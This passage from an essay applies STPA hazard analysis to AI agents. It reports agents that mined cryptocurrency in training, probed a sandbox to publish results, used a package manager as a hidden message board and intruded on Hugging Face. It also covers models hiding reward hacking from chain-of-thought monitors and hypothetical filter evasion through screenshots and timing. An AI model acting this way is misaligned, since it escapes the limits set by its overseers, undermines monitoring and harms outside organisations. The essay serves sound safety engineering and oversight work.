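Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio waves from nearby PCs that stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Some of the working oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

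The PCs are a better example of an unlisted action than the circuit itself. The circuit had gained an input that nobody had planned, but its output was the voltage that Layzell was measuring. Nobody had commanded the PCs to transmit anything, but they emitted radio waves simply by running, and the waves changed the behavior of the circuit in the same room. A diagram of the laboratory's commands and feedback would not have contained those waves.

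Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because the experimenter would have had to specify in advance every way the circuit and its surroundings could interact. Like the designer of a simulation, an analyst who draws a control structure can include only the interactions they think are relevant.

### Training computers that mined cryptocurrency

Recent language-model agents that acted outside their designed action sets have mostly done so through software. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Its developers trained ROME with reinforcement learning in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with restricted network access. They expected it to edit files, run programs and solve programming tasks within those limits.

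The cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining.

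No prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The report calls the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training, but it is unclear what goal mining would have served, since it did not help with the programming tasks. The developers found the relevant tool calls in the agent's logs, so the evidence of what the agent did is better than the evidence of why.

An analyst who had listed "edits a file", "builds the program" and "runs the tests" would have had no row for mining. If the list had included "executes code", mining would have fallen under the "provided" type, but the analyst would still have had to think of it. The developers discovered the problem through a firewall that monitored traffic and did not depend on a list of the agent's actions.

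### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case of an action that designers had tried to exclude. An internal model, built to work on its own for long periods, was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to the company's Slack, and the sandbox was supposed to block access to the outside world.

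The contest's rules ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed those rules. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up on submitting at this point.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. If the hazard is that outsiders can see unpublished research, then in the terms of the proof, the run became unrecoverable when the model published the result. It is easy to write the UCA "The model publishes results outside the company" afterward, but an analyst who believed the sandbox worked would have had no reason to list publishing among the model's actions.

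### An installation service that became a message board

A more serious incident began with a service that agents had permission to use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gave agents in training and evaluation access to a package manager, a service that programs can use to install software. In most of these settings, the agents were supposed to work separately from one another and without internet access.

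In May 2026, an agent left a note in the package manager asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents used the package manager as a message board, where they exchanged discoveries, and as a way to reach the internet. In July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to a cybersecurity test.

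This case could count as either an unforeseen purpose or an unlisted action, depending on how the analyst had listed the agent's actions. "Uses the package manager" would have had rows covering it, with variables such as whether a package is trustworthy, while "installs a package" would have had no row for leaving a note. Under either listing, the analyst would probably have missed that one agent can read what another has left behind. The notes connected controllers that the designers had meant to keep apart, so the diagram was missing a connection as well as a command.

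OpenAI's investigation hints at when to expect such behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An analyst can't list the actions outside the designed set, but can note that agents may start looking for them when a task has no permitted solution.

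### An ordinary UCA for comparison

Some surprising actions are on the list. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic had found three similar incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts.

The exercises called for actions like breaking into a computer, and this action was in the designed action set from the start. Anthropic stresses that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to end the task. The action was unsafe because the target was real. The UCA is "The model attacks a system that belongs to an outside organization", and its type is "provided".

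Anthropic also edited one of the transcripts to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that the situation was real. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still attacked. A UCA that covered only models with a false belief about the target would therefore have been too narrow.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior. In 25 of the cases, the agent also deceived someone to some degree. The catalogue can't show how common such behavior is, because more than half of the cases come from what companies chose to publish or share. METR also judged the agents by what their users wanted, so some cases may have involved only listed actions.

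### Four replies

A defender of STPA can deal with unlisted actions in several ways. Listing one very broad action or adding a catch-all UCA makes the four types exhaustive again. Redrawing the control structure or starting from hazards brings the analyst closer to a complete list but doesn't make the four types exhaustive.

The analyst can replace the agent's list of actions with one broad action, such as "runs a command" or "runs code on the test server". Everything the agent does through the tool is then a listed action, and the upload falls under "provided".

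Leveson and Thomas partly support this. They suggest that analysts begin with broad actions, such as a climb maneuver, and later refine them into pitch and thrust commands, but they warn against vague labels such as "Commands". The climb maneuver works as a starting point because an aircraft has a limited number of controls, so an analyst can finish refining it, whereas they could keep refining "runs a command" forever.

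The handbook's questions about the amount and direction of a parameter do not help much either, because they make little sense for the text of a program. OpenAI reports that in a later trial of the long-running model, after new safeguards had been added, several of the model's file searches became stuck, and it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. "Runs a command" covers this action, but the analyst still has to think of a context in which stopping everything would be hazardous.

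The analyst can keep the narrow list and add a catch-all UCA: "The agent takes an action that is not on the approved list." In the notation of the proof, the action set becomes *A* ∪ {other}, which includes every action the agent can take, so step 3 is true again.

The resulting UCA is odd because its context is "at any time", which makes it the kind of always-unsafe command that Leveson and Thomas expected engineers to leave out of the design. It also covers many harmless actions that aren't on the list, such as a setup script creating an empty folder. Strictly speaking, these harmless actions aren't UCAs unless the analyst counts "the agent is doing something nobody has analyzed" as a hazard.

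The resulting constraint is still useful because companies can enforce it by blocking any action that is not on the list or requiring a person to approve it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assumes that AI developers usually require human approval when an agent's command does not begin with an approved phrase. But the rest of the command can matter more than the phrase. For example, a command may be allowed because it begins with "run tests", even though the setup script that follows does something else.

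Somebody also has to maintain the list. The same paper examined AI developers' published safety rules and found command lists among the controls, but no named person or group responsible for writing them. The developers may have assigned that job without disclosing it. If nobody has the job, each new exception may look reasonable while the list as a whole becomes too permissive.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that people who are asked to approve too many actions get used to approving them. The paper instead proposes four sets of rules, which forbid some actions, require others, allow some without asking, and leave the rest for a person to confirm. A separate program would check each action before it takes effect, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent obeying the rules.

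Blocking can also make an agent much less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) describes a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. Even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Banning every unlisted action would close more of those routes but also block more harmless actions.

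A less obvious gap in the catch-all is that it covers only actions the agent takes. Suppose a release is due to go live in ten minutes and will charge customers twice, and nobody answers the billing agent's warnings. The agent could stop the release by running a setup script. If the analyst counts everything the agent can do, not running the script is a UCA of the "not provided" type. Under the catch-all, running it is also a UCA. Thomas's conflict check would flag this, and the best remedy is probably to give the agent a listed Pause Release command. But nobody can require an action that hasn't been named, so someone has to think of the emergency first.

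An analyst can redraw the control structure to include the new action. Leveson and Thomas allow an analysis to begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process, and to grow as the design develops. After learning of the message board, for example, an analyst could add an arrow for "leaves information in the package manager" and another for reading it. Applying the four questions to these arrows then produces sensible unsafe control actions, such as leaving test answers where other agents can read them.

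Each redrawing adds actions that the analyst now knows about, but it doesn't show that no others remain. In early July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package manager, which wiped the message board. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and found another way to leave messages, so a drawing that included only the original method would have been out of date within days.

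The analyst should therefore draw the new path as generally as possible. The description "any agent can leave information in any shared service that another agent reads" covers both versions of the message board, as well as services that nobody has misused yet. Drawing general paths makes redrawing more useful, though the analyst still learns about each kind of path only from an incident or by imagining it.

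The person who maintains the diagram also has to hear about the incident. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know the board existed.

An engineer can start from hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define regardless of their cause. The hazard "outsiders can read customer records" applies whether the agent emails the records, uploads them through a script or uses a method nobody has imagined. Without knowing any of the agent's actions, the engineer can turn this hazard into the constraint that only employees can read customer records.

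Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for cases where prevention fails. If the records become public, the company must detect it and limit the damage. ROME's developers benefited from such a check, although they had not derived it from STPA. The firewall reported forbidden traffic regardless of which program had sent it. Checks on the system's state can also cover physical effects. A thermometer in the server room detects heat whether it comes from a load test or from the agent's calculations.

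This reply doesn't repair the classification of UCAs, because the analyst starts without a UCA to classify. It does help make the list of UCAs more complete, since the analyst can work backward from a hazard to its possible causes and may find actions that nobody had drawn in the control structure. However, the analyst can only work backward from hazards that have been listed. If the developers of an agent like ROME had listed only "the agent damages other users' files", mining would have violated none of their constraints.

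Some hazards are also hard to turn into automatic checks. In a benchmark reported by Dantas, language models translated ordinary sentences into a formal planning language, and between 24.8 and 34.2 percent of the translations had the correct meaning. People can write the rules themselves, but any mistake in the translation means the program doesn't check for exactly the intended hazard.

### Broad and narrow actions for the billing agent

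The analyst's choice of words decides how much work remains for the context. Here are three ways to describe what the billing agent does on the test server:

| Listed action | A UCA it produces | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the approved tests | ...while customers are paying their bills | The agent may do other things on the server |
| Runs a script that contacts an outside address | ...when the script handles customer records | Someone has to determine whether a given script does this |
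| Runs code on the test server | ...when the code leads to a hazard | The UCA only repeats the definition of a UCA |

If engineers list an action as "runs the approved tests", they can immediately derive a practical constraint, such as keeping load tests out of busy hours. But a list of actions this specific omits the setup script. The broader action "runs code on the test server" includes that script and any other code run there, but the unsafe control action derived from it is too general to help an engineer recognize which scripts are harmful.

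Describing scripts by their effects is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the analyst keeps the broad action and describes its context with three yes-or-no variables: whether the code contacts an outside address, whether it handles customer records, and whether it changes anything in live use. The table then has eight rows, and every script falls into one of them. If the analyst chose the right effects, the harmful rows are easy to identify.

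Engineers must now decide which row a script belongs to. A script of 20 lines, each chosen from 50 common instructions, can take 50²⁰ forms, or about 10³⁴. Nobody can judge them one by one, and a classic result in computer science rules out a general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Engineers can sometimes avoid having to classify scripts by controlling the effect itself. If the test server has no connection to the outside world, nobody has to work out whether a script would use one. This works only if the connection is actually closed, and OpenAI wrongly believed that its sandbox met this condition.

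Doshi and colleagues follow a similar approach with a smaller agent that manages a calendar. It has three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. Each tool carries labels for what it can do and whether its data are private, and rules prevent private data from flowing into email. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a formal model. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed useful work.

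That guarantee applies to the three tools in the model. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general one. Even this agent has an open-ended action, since an email can contain any text. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues. Sending email was one of the modeled actions, so the leak is an ordinary UCA of the "provided" type, but an analyst could easily overlook it.

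The billing company could also change the agent instead of the analysis. Engineers could remove the setup script and let the agent choose from three prepared setups. The designed action set would then be much closer to what the agent can do, and the premise of the proof would be nearly true. The agent would be less useful, because it could no longer investigate a fault that none of the three setups reproduces. That may be acceptable for a billing assistant, but an agent like ROME would lose much more of its usefulness, because its job is to write and run new programs.

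## Does an agent that adapts to defenses undo a finished analysis?

The billing company removes the setup script and adds a filter to its mail server that blocks outgoing messages containing customer records. Engineers test the filter with 1,000 such messages. It blocks them all, so they close the analysis. Some weeks later, the agent has to prove to a supplier that a payment went through. The filter blocks the agent's first message, so the agent sends a screenshot of the same records, which gets through because the filter reads only text.

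An agent can adapt like this within one task, through notes it keeps between tasks, or through further training. If the developers reward closed tickets, and the agent closes more of them when it happens to send screenshots, training will make screenshots more common even if the agent has no representation of the filter.

### Why the UCA was already on the list

Defenders of STPA have a strong reply to this case. "The billing agent sends customer records to an outside address" was a UCA before the company installed a filter, and it stayed on the list afterward. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to omit a UCA because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work as intended, may be too weak or may not suit the situation. They add that engineers would want to prevent the UCA anyway. For example, nobody would deliberately design Autobrake to stay off during a landing just because the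 crew can brake by hand. Ideally, analysts also do the analysis before any safeguards exist, so they can't use one as a reason to omit a UCA.

An agent that learns to defeat a safeguard therefore need not create a new UCA. It changes the loss scenarios and the value of the evidence:

| Part of the analysis | Before the screenshot | After the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| UCA | The agent sends customer records to an outside address | The same |
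| Constraint | The agent must not send customer records to an outside address | The same |
| Loss scenario | The filter is switched off when the agent sends the records | Also: the agent sends the records as an image, which the filter can't read |
| Evidence | The filter blocked all 1,000 test messages | Still true, but all the test messages were text |

The reconstructed proof supports this reply because none of its premises concerns how the controller chooses its actions. The proof therefore still holds if the agent's learned preferences change.

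### Safeguards that nobody counted as safeguards

The reply works for defenses that the analysts recognized as defenses, but they may also have relied on protections that they treated as facts. For example, they might judge a request for outside messaging harmless because the agent has no access to the customer database. That judgment depends on the permission system. If the agent finds a way to read the database without permission, the request becomes hazardous, but the analysts have already struck out its row.

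Analysts have to make some such assumptions about what is possible, because if every lock, permission and colleague could fail at any moment, almost every message in the table would count as hazardous.

Ruling out a row too optimistically can stay harmless for years in the analysis of a brake unit, because nothing in the system searches for exceptions. An agent that tries another route whenever it is blocked is much more likely to find one. Engineers who rule out a row because something "can't happen" should therefore record what prevents it, so they know which rows to reassess if the agent gets past that protection.

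### Contexts that the agent brings about

A context table lists combinations of conditions without recording how often they occur or what causes them. The train's door controller has little influence over most of its contexts, since it can't start a fire or move the train. The billing agent, however, can choose some of its contexts and create others.

If the mail filter is off for ten minutes every night while the server restarts, and the agent sends its messages evenly over the day, about one message in 144 goes out unfiltered. Once the agent learns that messages the filter would block go through during the restart, it may send all of them then. It could also ask the IT department for an extra restart. The context "filter off" hasn't changed, but it now coincides with exactly the messages that the filter should stop.

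This doesn't change the list of UCAs, because STPA doesn't rank them by likelihood. It does matter to a company that has time to address only some of them and picks the most likely. Leveson and Thomas warn against dismissing causes as too unlikely, which they call a very common source of accidents. In one of their examples, a chemical company determined in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The engineers of a new plant still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

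The catalyst changed slowly, for reasons unrelated to the plants' defenses. A frequency that engineers measured last year is an even worse guide if the controller chooses when to act.

Engineers can also treat the preparation as a separate UCA of the type "provided", such as "The agent requests a server restart when it has a blocked message waiting". As with the permission requests, the analysis will include this UCA only if the hazard covers what the agent is able to do, for instance "the agent can send unfiltered mail to outsiders".

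### A diagram that no longer matches the company

Adaptation can also weaken the control structure while its diagram stays the same. Leveson and Thomas describe how this happened before a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow TCAS if an air traffic controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. The air traffic system was also designed for two controllers to be on duty.

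The Swiss control center had not followed the two-person rule at night for some time. The airline involved had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and apparently either nobody had the job of checking or nobody did the checking. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible warning, and the controller did not know. A diagram of the controllers and their commands would have looked the same on the night of the collision as on the day the system entered service.

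At the billing company, the developer is supposed to judge each of the agent's permission requests. After 300 sensible requests, the developer may start approving them within seconds. This habit can form without any planning by the agent, but an agent that selects actions for their effect can learn to exploit it, for example by sending its less sensible requests on Friday afternoons. The diagram would still include the arrow labeled "grants or refuses permissions" even after the developer had stopped refusing anything.

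Step four of STPA covers this decline, since one of the flaws it lists is a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time. Leveson and Thomas mention a similar decline at NASA, which set up an independent authority for technical decisions after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Government auditors later documented that the authority had become less independent.

### Checking the assumptions

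The handbook's main tool against such changes is the *leading indicator*, a warning sign that an assumption behind the design has failed or is weakening. Leveson and Thomas adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. For each indicator, engineers should record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it is false.

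TCAS was required to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, a density its designers expected traffic to reach by 1990 and not to exceed for the next 20 years. A change in the rules for spacing aircraft would be a *signpost*, an event that prompts engineers to check this assumption. The handbook also distinguishes *shaping actions*, which keep an assumption true (such as a physical interlock), from *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure (such as an automatic shutdown).

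For the billing agent, the records could look like this:

| Assumption | Check | When to check | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter recognizes customer records in every format | Search outgoing mail for invented customers that engineers have added to the database | Every week, and after each update to the agent | Stop all mail to outsiders |
| The developer judges each permission request | Insert an unreasonable request | Every month, and when approvals become unusually fast | Require a second approver |
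| The agent can't read the database without permission | Try to read it from the agent's account | After any change to the servers | Move the database to a separate network |

Leveson and Thomas suggest that an organization independent of the project's managers could watch the indicators, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. They also want every occurrence of a hazard to lead to a complete review of the safety process. After the screenshot, the engineers should both make the filter read images and ask why all 1,000 test messages were text.

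If the agent finds a new way to commit a known UCA, the engineers need to revise the loss scenarios and the tests, but they don't have to repeat all four steps of the analysis. They need to return to the UCAs only if the case also reveals an unlisted action, a missing context variable or a missing hazard.

Leading indicators have two weaknesses here. First, assumptions about an agent can fail quickly. An assumption about air traffic may hold for 20 years, while OpenAI's agents replaced their deleted message board within days. Second, an indicator is itself a form of feedback. TCAS's designers assumed that the other aircraft would not thwart the escape with an abrupt maneuver. That is reasonable to expect of pilots, who also want to avoid a collision. But if developers reward an agent for passing its checks, training may produce an agent that passes them without keeping the assumption true.

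### Treating the agent as an adversary

Security engineers have long faced opponents who adapt. In 2013, William Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for security. As in ordinary STPA, analysts begin with the losses and the system states that make them possible, then work out how to keep the system out of those states whoever the attacker is. Security teams often begin instead with a list of attackers and their methods.

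The handbook includes security in much the same way. The UCAs stay as they are, and in step four the analyst adds an attacker as a possible cause. The attacker may have introduced a flaw in the control algorithm, or may fake, alter, intercept or disclose feedback and commands. In one example, Autobrake sends the Brake command, but an attacker has already switched the brakes into a mode that bypasses the unit.

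This fits an adaptive agent fairly well, because an adversary is another cause of a UCA, not a new type. However, the attackers in the handbook's examples interfere with a controller from outside, whereas the billing agent that evades the filter is itself the controller. An analyst can still use the security questions by asking what would happen if the agent itself faked the feedback or chose the worst moment for a command.

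*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that STPA-Sec neglects problems that matter for security but not for safety, and proposes following the system's data instead. A leak of customer records is one such problem. The billing company's analysis covers it because somebody listed it as a hazard, but a control structure, which shows who commands whom, doesn't show where each copy of a record goes.

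Another criticism is that STPA gives analysts little guidance on deliberate causes. An attack depends on what the attacker wants, what they can do and which parts of the system they can reach, but the generic list of causes in step four covers none of these. For a learned controller, the goal is the hardest of the three to identify, since engineers often can't tell which outcome the controller pursues.

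Adaptation also makes gaps in the list of loss scenarios more harmful. Suppose customer records could get past the filter in ten ways, and engineers block nine. If the ten ways are random faults that occur equally often, this prevents 90 percent of the leaks. But an agent that keeps trying until a message goes out may use the tenth way every time, so the nine repairs may prevent nothing. Engineers would do better with a measure that prevents leaks through all ten, such as giving the agent payment confirmations that contain no customer data.

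### Reports to an overseer

Besides acting on the company's systems, the agent can change what happens through what it reports. Every evening, the billing agent sends the developer a summary of the day's tests, which the developer uses to decide whether to approve the next release. In a control structure, this summary is feedback because it goes up from the agent to the developer. In step three, the analyst examines only control actions, so nobody asks when the summary would be unsafe.

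Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by authority as well as purpose. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the pilots have no authority over the controllers and so do not control them.

When an agent chooses its reports for their effect, they are feedback if classified by authority but resemble control actions if classified by purpose. The billing agent has no authority over the developer, so its summary is feedback. But if it words the summary to get the release approved, the summary serves a goal, as a control action does. Permission requests raise the same problem because they also go up to the developer but are in the agent's designed action set.

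The handbook's defense is that step four will catch a misfiled control action. Thomas's newer procedure makes this defense clearer, because every scenario of unsafe feedback has the same two parts. For the Mars Polar Lander, these are "the touchdown feedback does not indicate that the lander is in the air" and "the lander is actually in the air".

Thomas also arranges the ways in which a controller's beliefs can go wrong under the same four headings as UCAs. He uses them for a controller that mishandles its inputs, but they also yield four types of unsafe feedback:

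| UCA type | Faulty update of a belief | The agent's summary to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The belief is not updated, or a default belief remains | The summary omits a failed test, and the developer assumes that it passed |
| Provided | The belief is updated incorrectly | The summary lists a failed test as passed |
| Too early or too late | The belief is updated too early or too late | The agent reports the failure after the developer has approved the release |
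| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Updates stop too soon or continue too long | The agent stops reporting on a load test that is still running |

### Does step four catch a misfiled report?

The handbook's defense works for an outright false report if the analyst also examines the developer as a controller. "The developer approves the release when the tests have failed" is then a UCA. By asking why it might occur, the analyst finds the scenario in which the summary does not show the failure. An analyst who examines only the agent's commands never asks that question, because the UCA belongs to the developer.

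Reports can also mislead without being false. For example, an agent might repeat a test that fails nine times out of ten until it passes, then report only the passing run. The handbook mentions a similar case, in which sensors provide correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. An analyst who remembers this item might think of the repeated test.

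A report that is both true and complete is harder to identify as a cause. The summary might list the failed test and then add, correctly, that the largest customer is waiting for the release. Because the feedback shows the context, the analyst has to ask why the developer would approve the release anyway. Thomas reports that when experts on a real project were asked this question, one of their answers was that the controller had also received other information that made the decision look reasonable. The procedure therefore allows for this case, but the analyst would have to come up with the sentence about the customer as a possible cause.

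The causes suggested in step four are also mostly equipment faults, such as lost power, delays, wear and inaccurate measurement. A faulty sensor doesn't favor errors that would get a release approved. This affects which remedies work. Thomas suggests adding a radar altimeter to the Polar Lander, so that one bad touchdown signal can't shut down the engines. If each of two sensors is wrong once in 100 landings and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same landing once in 10,000. A second summary by the same agent would add almost no protection, because whatever led it to mislead the developer in the first would probably affect the second.

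Leveson and Thomas call independence an engineering assumption worth revisiting, because many accidents have involved backups that failed from a common cause. The blowout preventer at the Deepwater Horizon oil well had redundant parts with a shared weakness. Test-server data that the agent can't alter would be a better second source than anything the agent writes.

The simplest repair is to draw the summary twice, as feedback to the developer and as a control action of the agent. Step three then produces the UCA "The agent reports that the tests passed when they failed" and a direct constraint on the agent. The four types fit reports without any change, and only the direction of the arrow had kept the analyst from applying them. Doing this for everything the agent writes would produce a very long list, so analysts could start with the reports that people base approvals on.

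### When selection changes the feedback

A controller's feedback can become unreliable even if the controller doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an early case. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random mutations, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

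Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test could not detect the fast ones.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but speeds still rose. Some organisms now used the inputs to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

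The organisms had no model of Ofria or of his test. He removed those that looked fast in the test, leaving those whose speed the test did not reveal. An STPA analyst would call this unsafe feedback, although the measuring program worked as specified.

Training a language model can have a similar effect on its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Developers read this text to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

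Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is evidence from one small run, and the features of the solutions are only signs of shortcuts. The result also doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, since a penalty on mentioning shortcuts is enough to make mentions rarer. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google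 does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that developers may then miss misbehavior, or notice it but wrongly think it was unintentional. Later models that learn from the affected models' reasoning may inherit the problem. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor the reasoning, so the accidents weakened its conclusions less than they might have.

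Developers may also rely on this feedback before anyone has a way to test it. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. The ability weakens the assumption that the model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer, though it doesn't prove that the model uses this control to mislead anyone.

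An analyst can classify the training accident with STPA by treating the developers as controllers. Training is one of their control actions, and the UCA, of type "provided", is "The developers penalize the model's written reasoning when they rely on it to detect shortcuts". A rule against deliberately penalizing the reasoning would not have prevented Google's accident, because nobody had meant to penalize it. To prevent such accidents, someone would have to check before each run which parts of the model's output the penalty can affect.

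## Have analyses of AI systems met hazards that fit none of the four types?

Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems ranging from an infection alarm for premature babies to an agent that writes a company's code. In six such studies from 2024 to 2026, nobody reported an unsafe command outside the four types. This supports the handbook's claim less than it seems to, because the controllers in several of the studies were mostly people and some entries were listed under the wrong type.

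### Who gave the commands

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined three systems in *From Silos to Systems*: a linear model that estimates premature babies' risk of sepsis, a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their nine control diagrams covered each system's development as well as its use. The controllers included data teams, a hospital database manager, and, in the insulin case, the learning program and the pump. The sepsis alarm normally supports a physician's decision, but if a hospital requires physicians to use it, Rismani and colleagues treat it as a controller of the physicians.

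Rismani and colleagues found that step three worked "with minimal modification". They kept the four types and also grouped the unsafe control actions by origin. Some came from malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others came from bad design choices or misuse, such as a safety filter set to let harmful images through, or from poor coordination between teams. These groups describe causes, so each can include actions of any of the four types. The main change was in step four, where they added loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards adapt. None of the three systems was an agent that pursues tasks on its own.

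*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) includes a hypothetical agent that an intelligence agency uses to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. The controllers are human operators, who check samples of the chats and can update the agent or take it out of service. The study lists four unsafe control actions, one for each type, and all four belong to the operators. They leave an inadequate agent in service, update it needlessly, withdraw it too late, or put it back into service because they believe it is safe.

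The agent appears only in the controlled process, although it behaves much like a goal-directed controller. In one loss scenario, it predicts which chats the operators will sample and follows their instructions only for those. In another, it decides that one group is harmless and hides that it no longer flags the group's chats. If the analysts had treated the agent as a controller, they could have written "The agent does not flag a chat in which people plan a bombing", which is a UCA of the "not provided" type. Instead, they recorded such behavior as a process carrying out the operators' commands improperly, so they never had to classify the agent's actions under the four types.

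*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) comes closer to a test. It models a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which the researchers reconstructed from public documents. There are three controllers: the software engineers, a safety and security team, and the agent. The researchers used standard STPA and listed 22 UCAs for seven control actions. Sixteen of the UCAs belong to people, such as the safety team shutting the agent down after it has already produced harmful output. The other six belong to the agent:

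| Type | Writing code | Executing shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Doesn't write code for a valid task | Doesn't execute commands that the task requires |
| Provided | Writes code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content | Executes commands that go beyond the task |
| Wrong timing | Writes code before it has the full specification, or after an engineer has canceled the task | None listed |
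| Wrong duration | None listed | None listed |

The entry "executes commands that go beyond the task" covers almost anything harmful that an agent might do with a command line. An entry this broad is unlikely to leave a hazard unclassified, but it does little to help an engineer recognize a dangerous command.

The duration column is empty for all seven control actions, including those taken by people, although an example would have been easy to find. The safety team can replace the agent's output with that of a more trusted model, and it could stop doing so too soon.

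### Errors in the wrong column

The drone experiment by Senczyszyn and colleagues is more revealing because a trained network was the controller. They treated "Obstacle Avoidance" as one control action. Three of its UCAs are ordinary: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, makes an avoidance maneuver when nothing is there, or reacts too late. The fourth, that the drone avoids the obstacle with too little "magnitude", is in the duration column but concerns amount. The handbook puts wrong amounts under "provided".

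Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the drone's failures in simulation mainly to this misplaced UCA, in which maneuvers were too weak or too strong. They flew 20 trials in each of several conditions. With a single tree and no wind, the drone always reached its target, although it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-meter minimum. It succeeded in 90 percent of trials with a cluster of three trees, and in 55 percent with one tree and a wind of 9 meters per second. An analyst who relied on the column heading to explain these failures would have looked for maneuvers that ended too soon.

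Their general list of ways a learned controller goes wrong also includes magnitude and leaves out duration. That suits a drone whose network outputs numbers many times a second, because each output is brief and an engineer is more likely to notice its size than its duration. A separate column for wrong amounts might therefore be useful for learned vehicle controllers, even though "provided" already covers them.

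The chat-monitoring study has a similar problem in its general table of causes. The table's key lists the four UCA types and two labels for commands that the process doesn't carry out or carries out badly. But some rows use labels that aren't in the key: "wrong control action provided", "control action not effective" and "control action interrupted". Other rows list all four types at once, so the classification adds almost no information about them.

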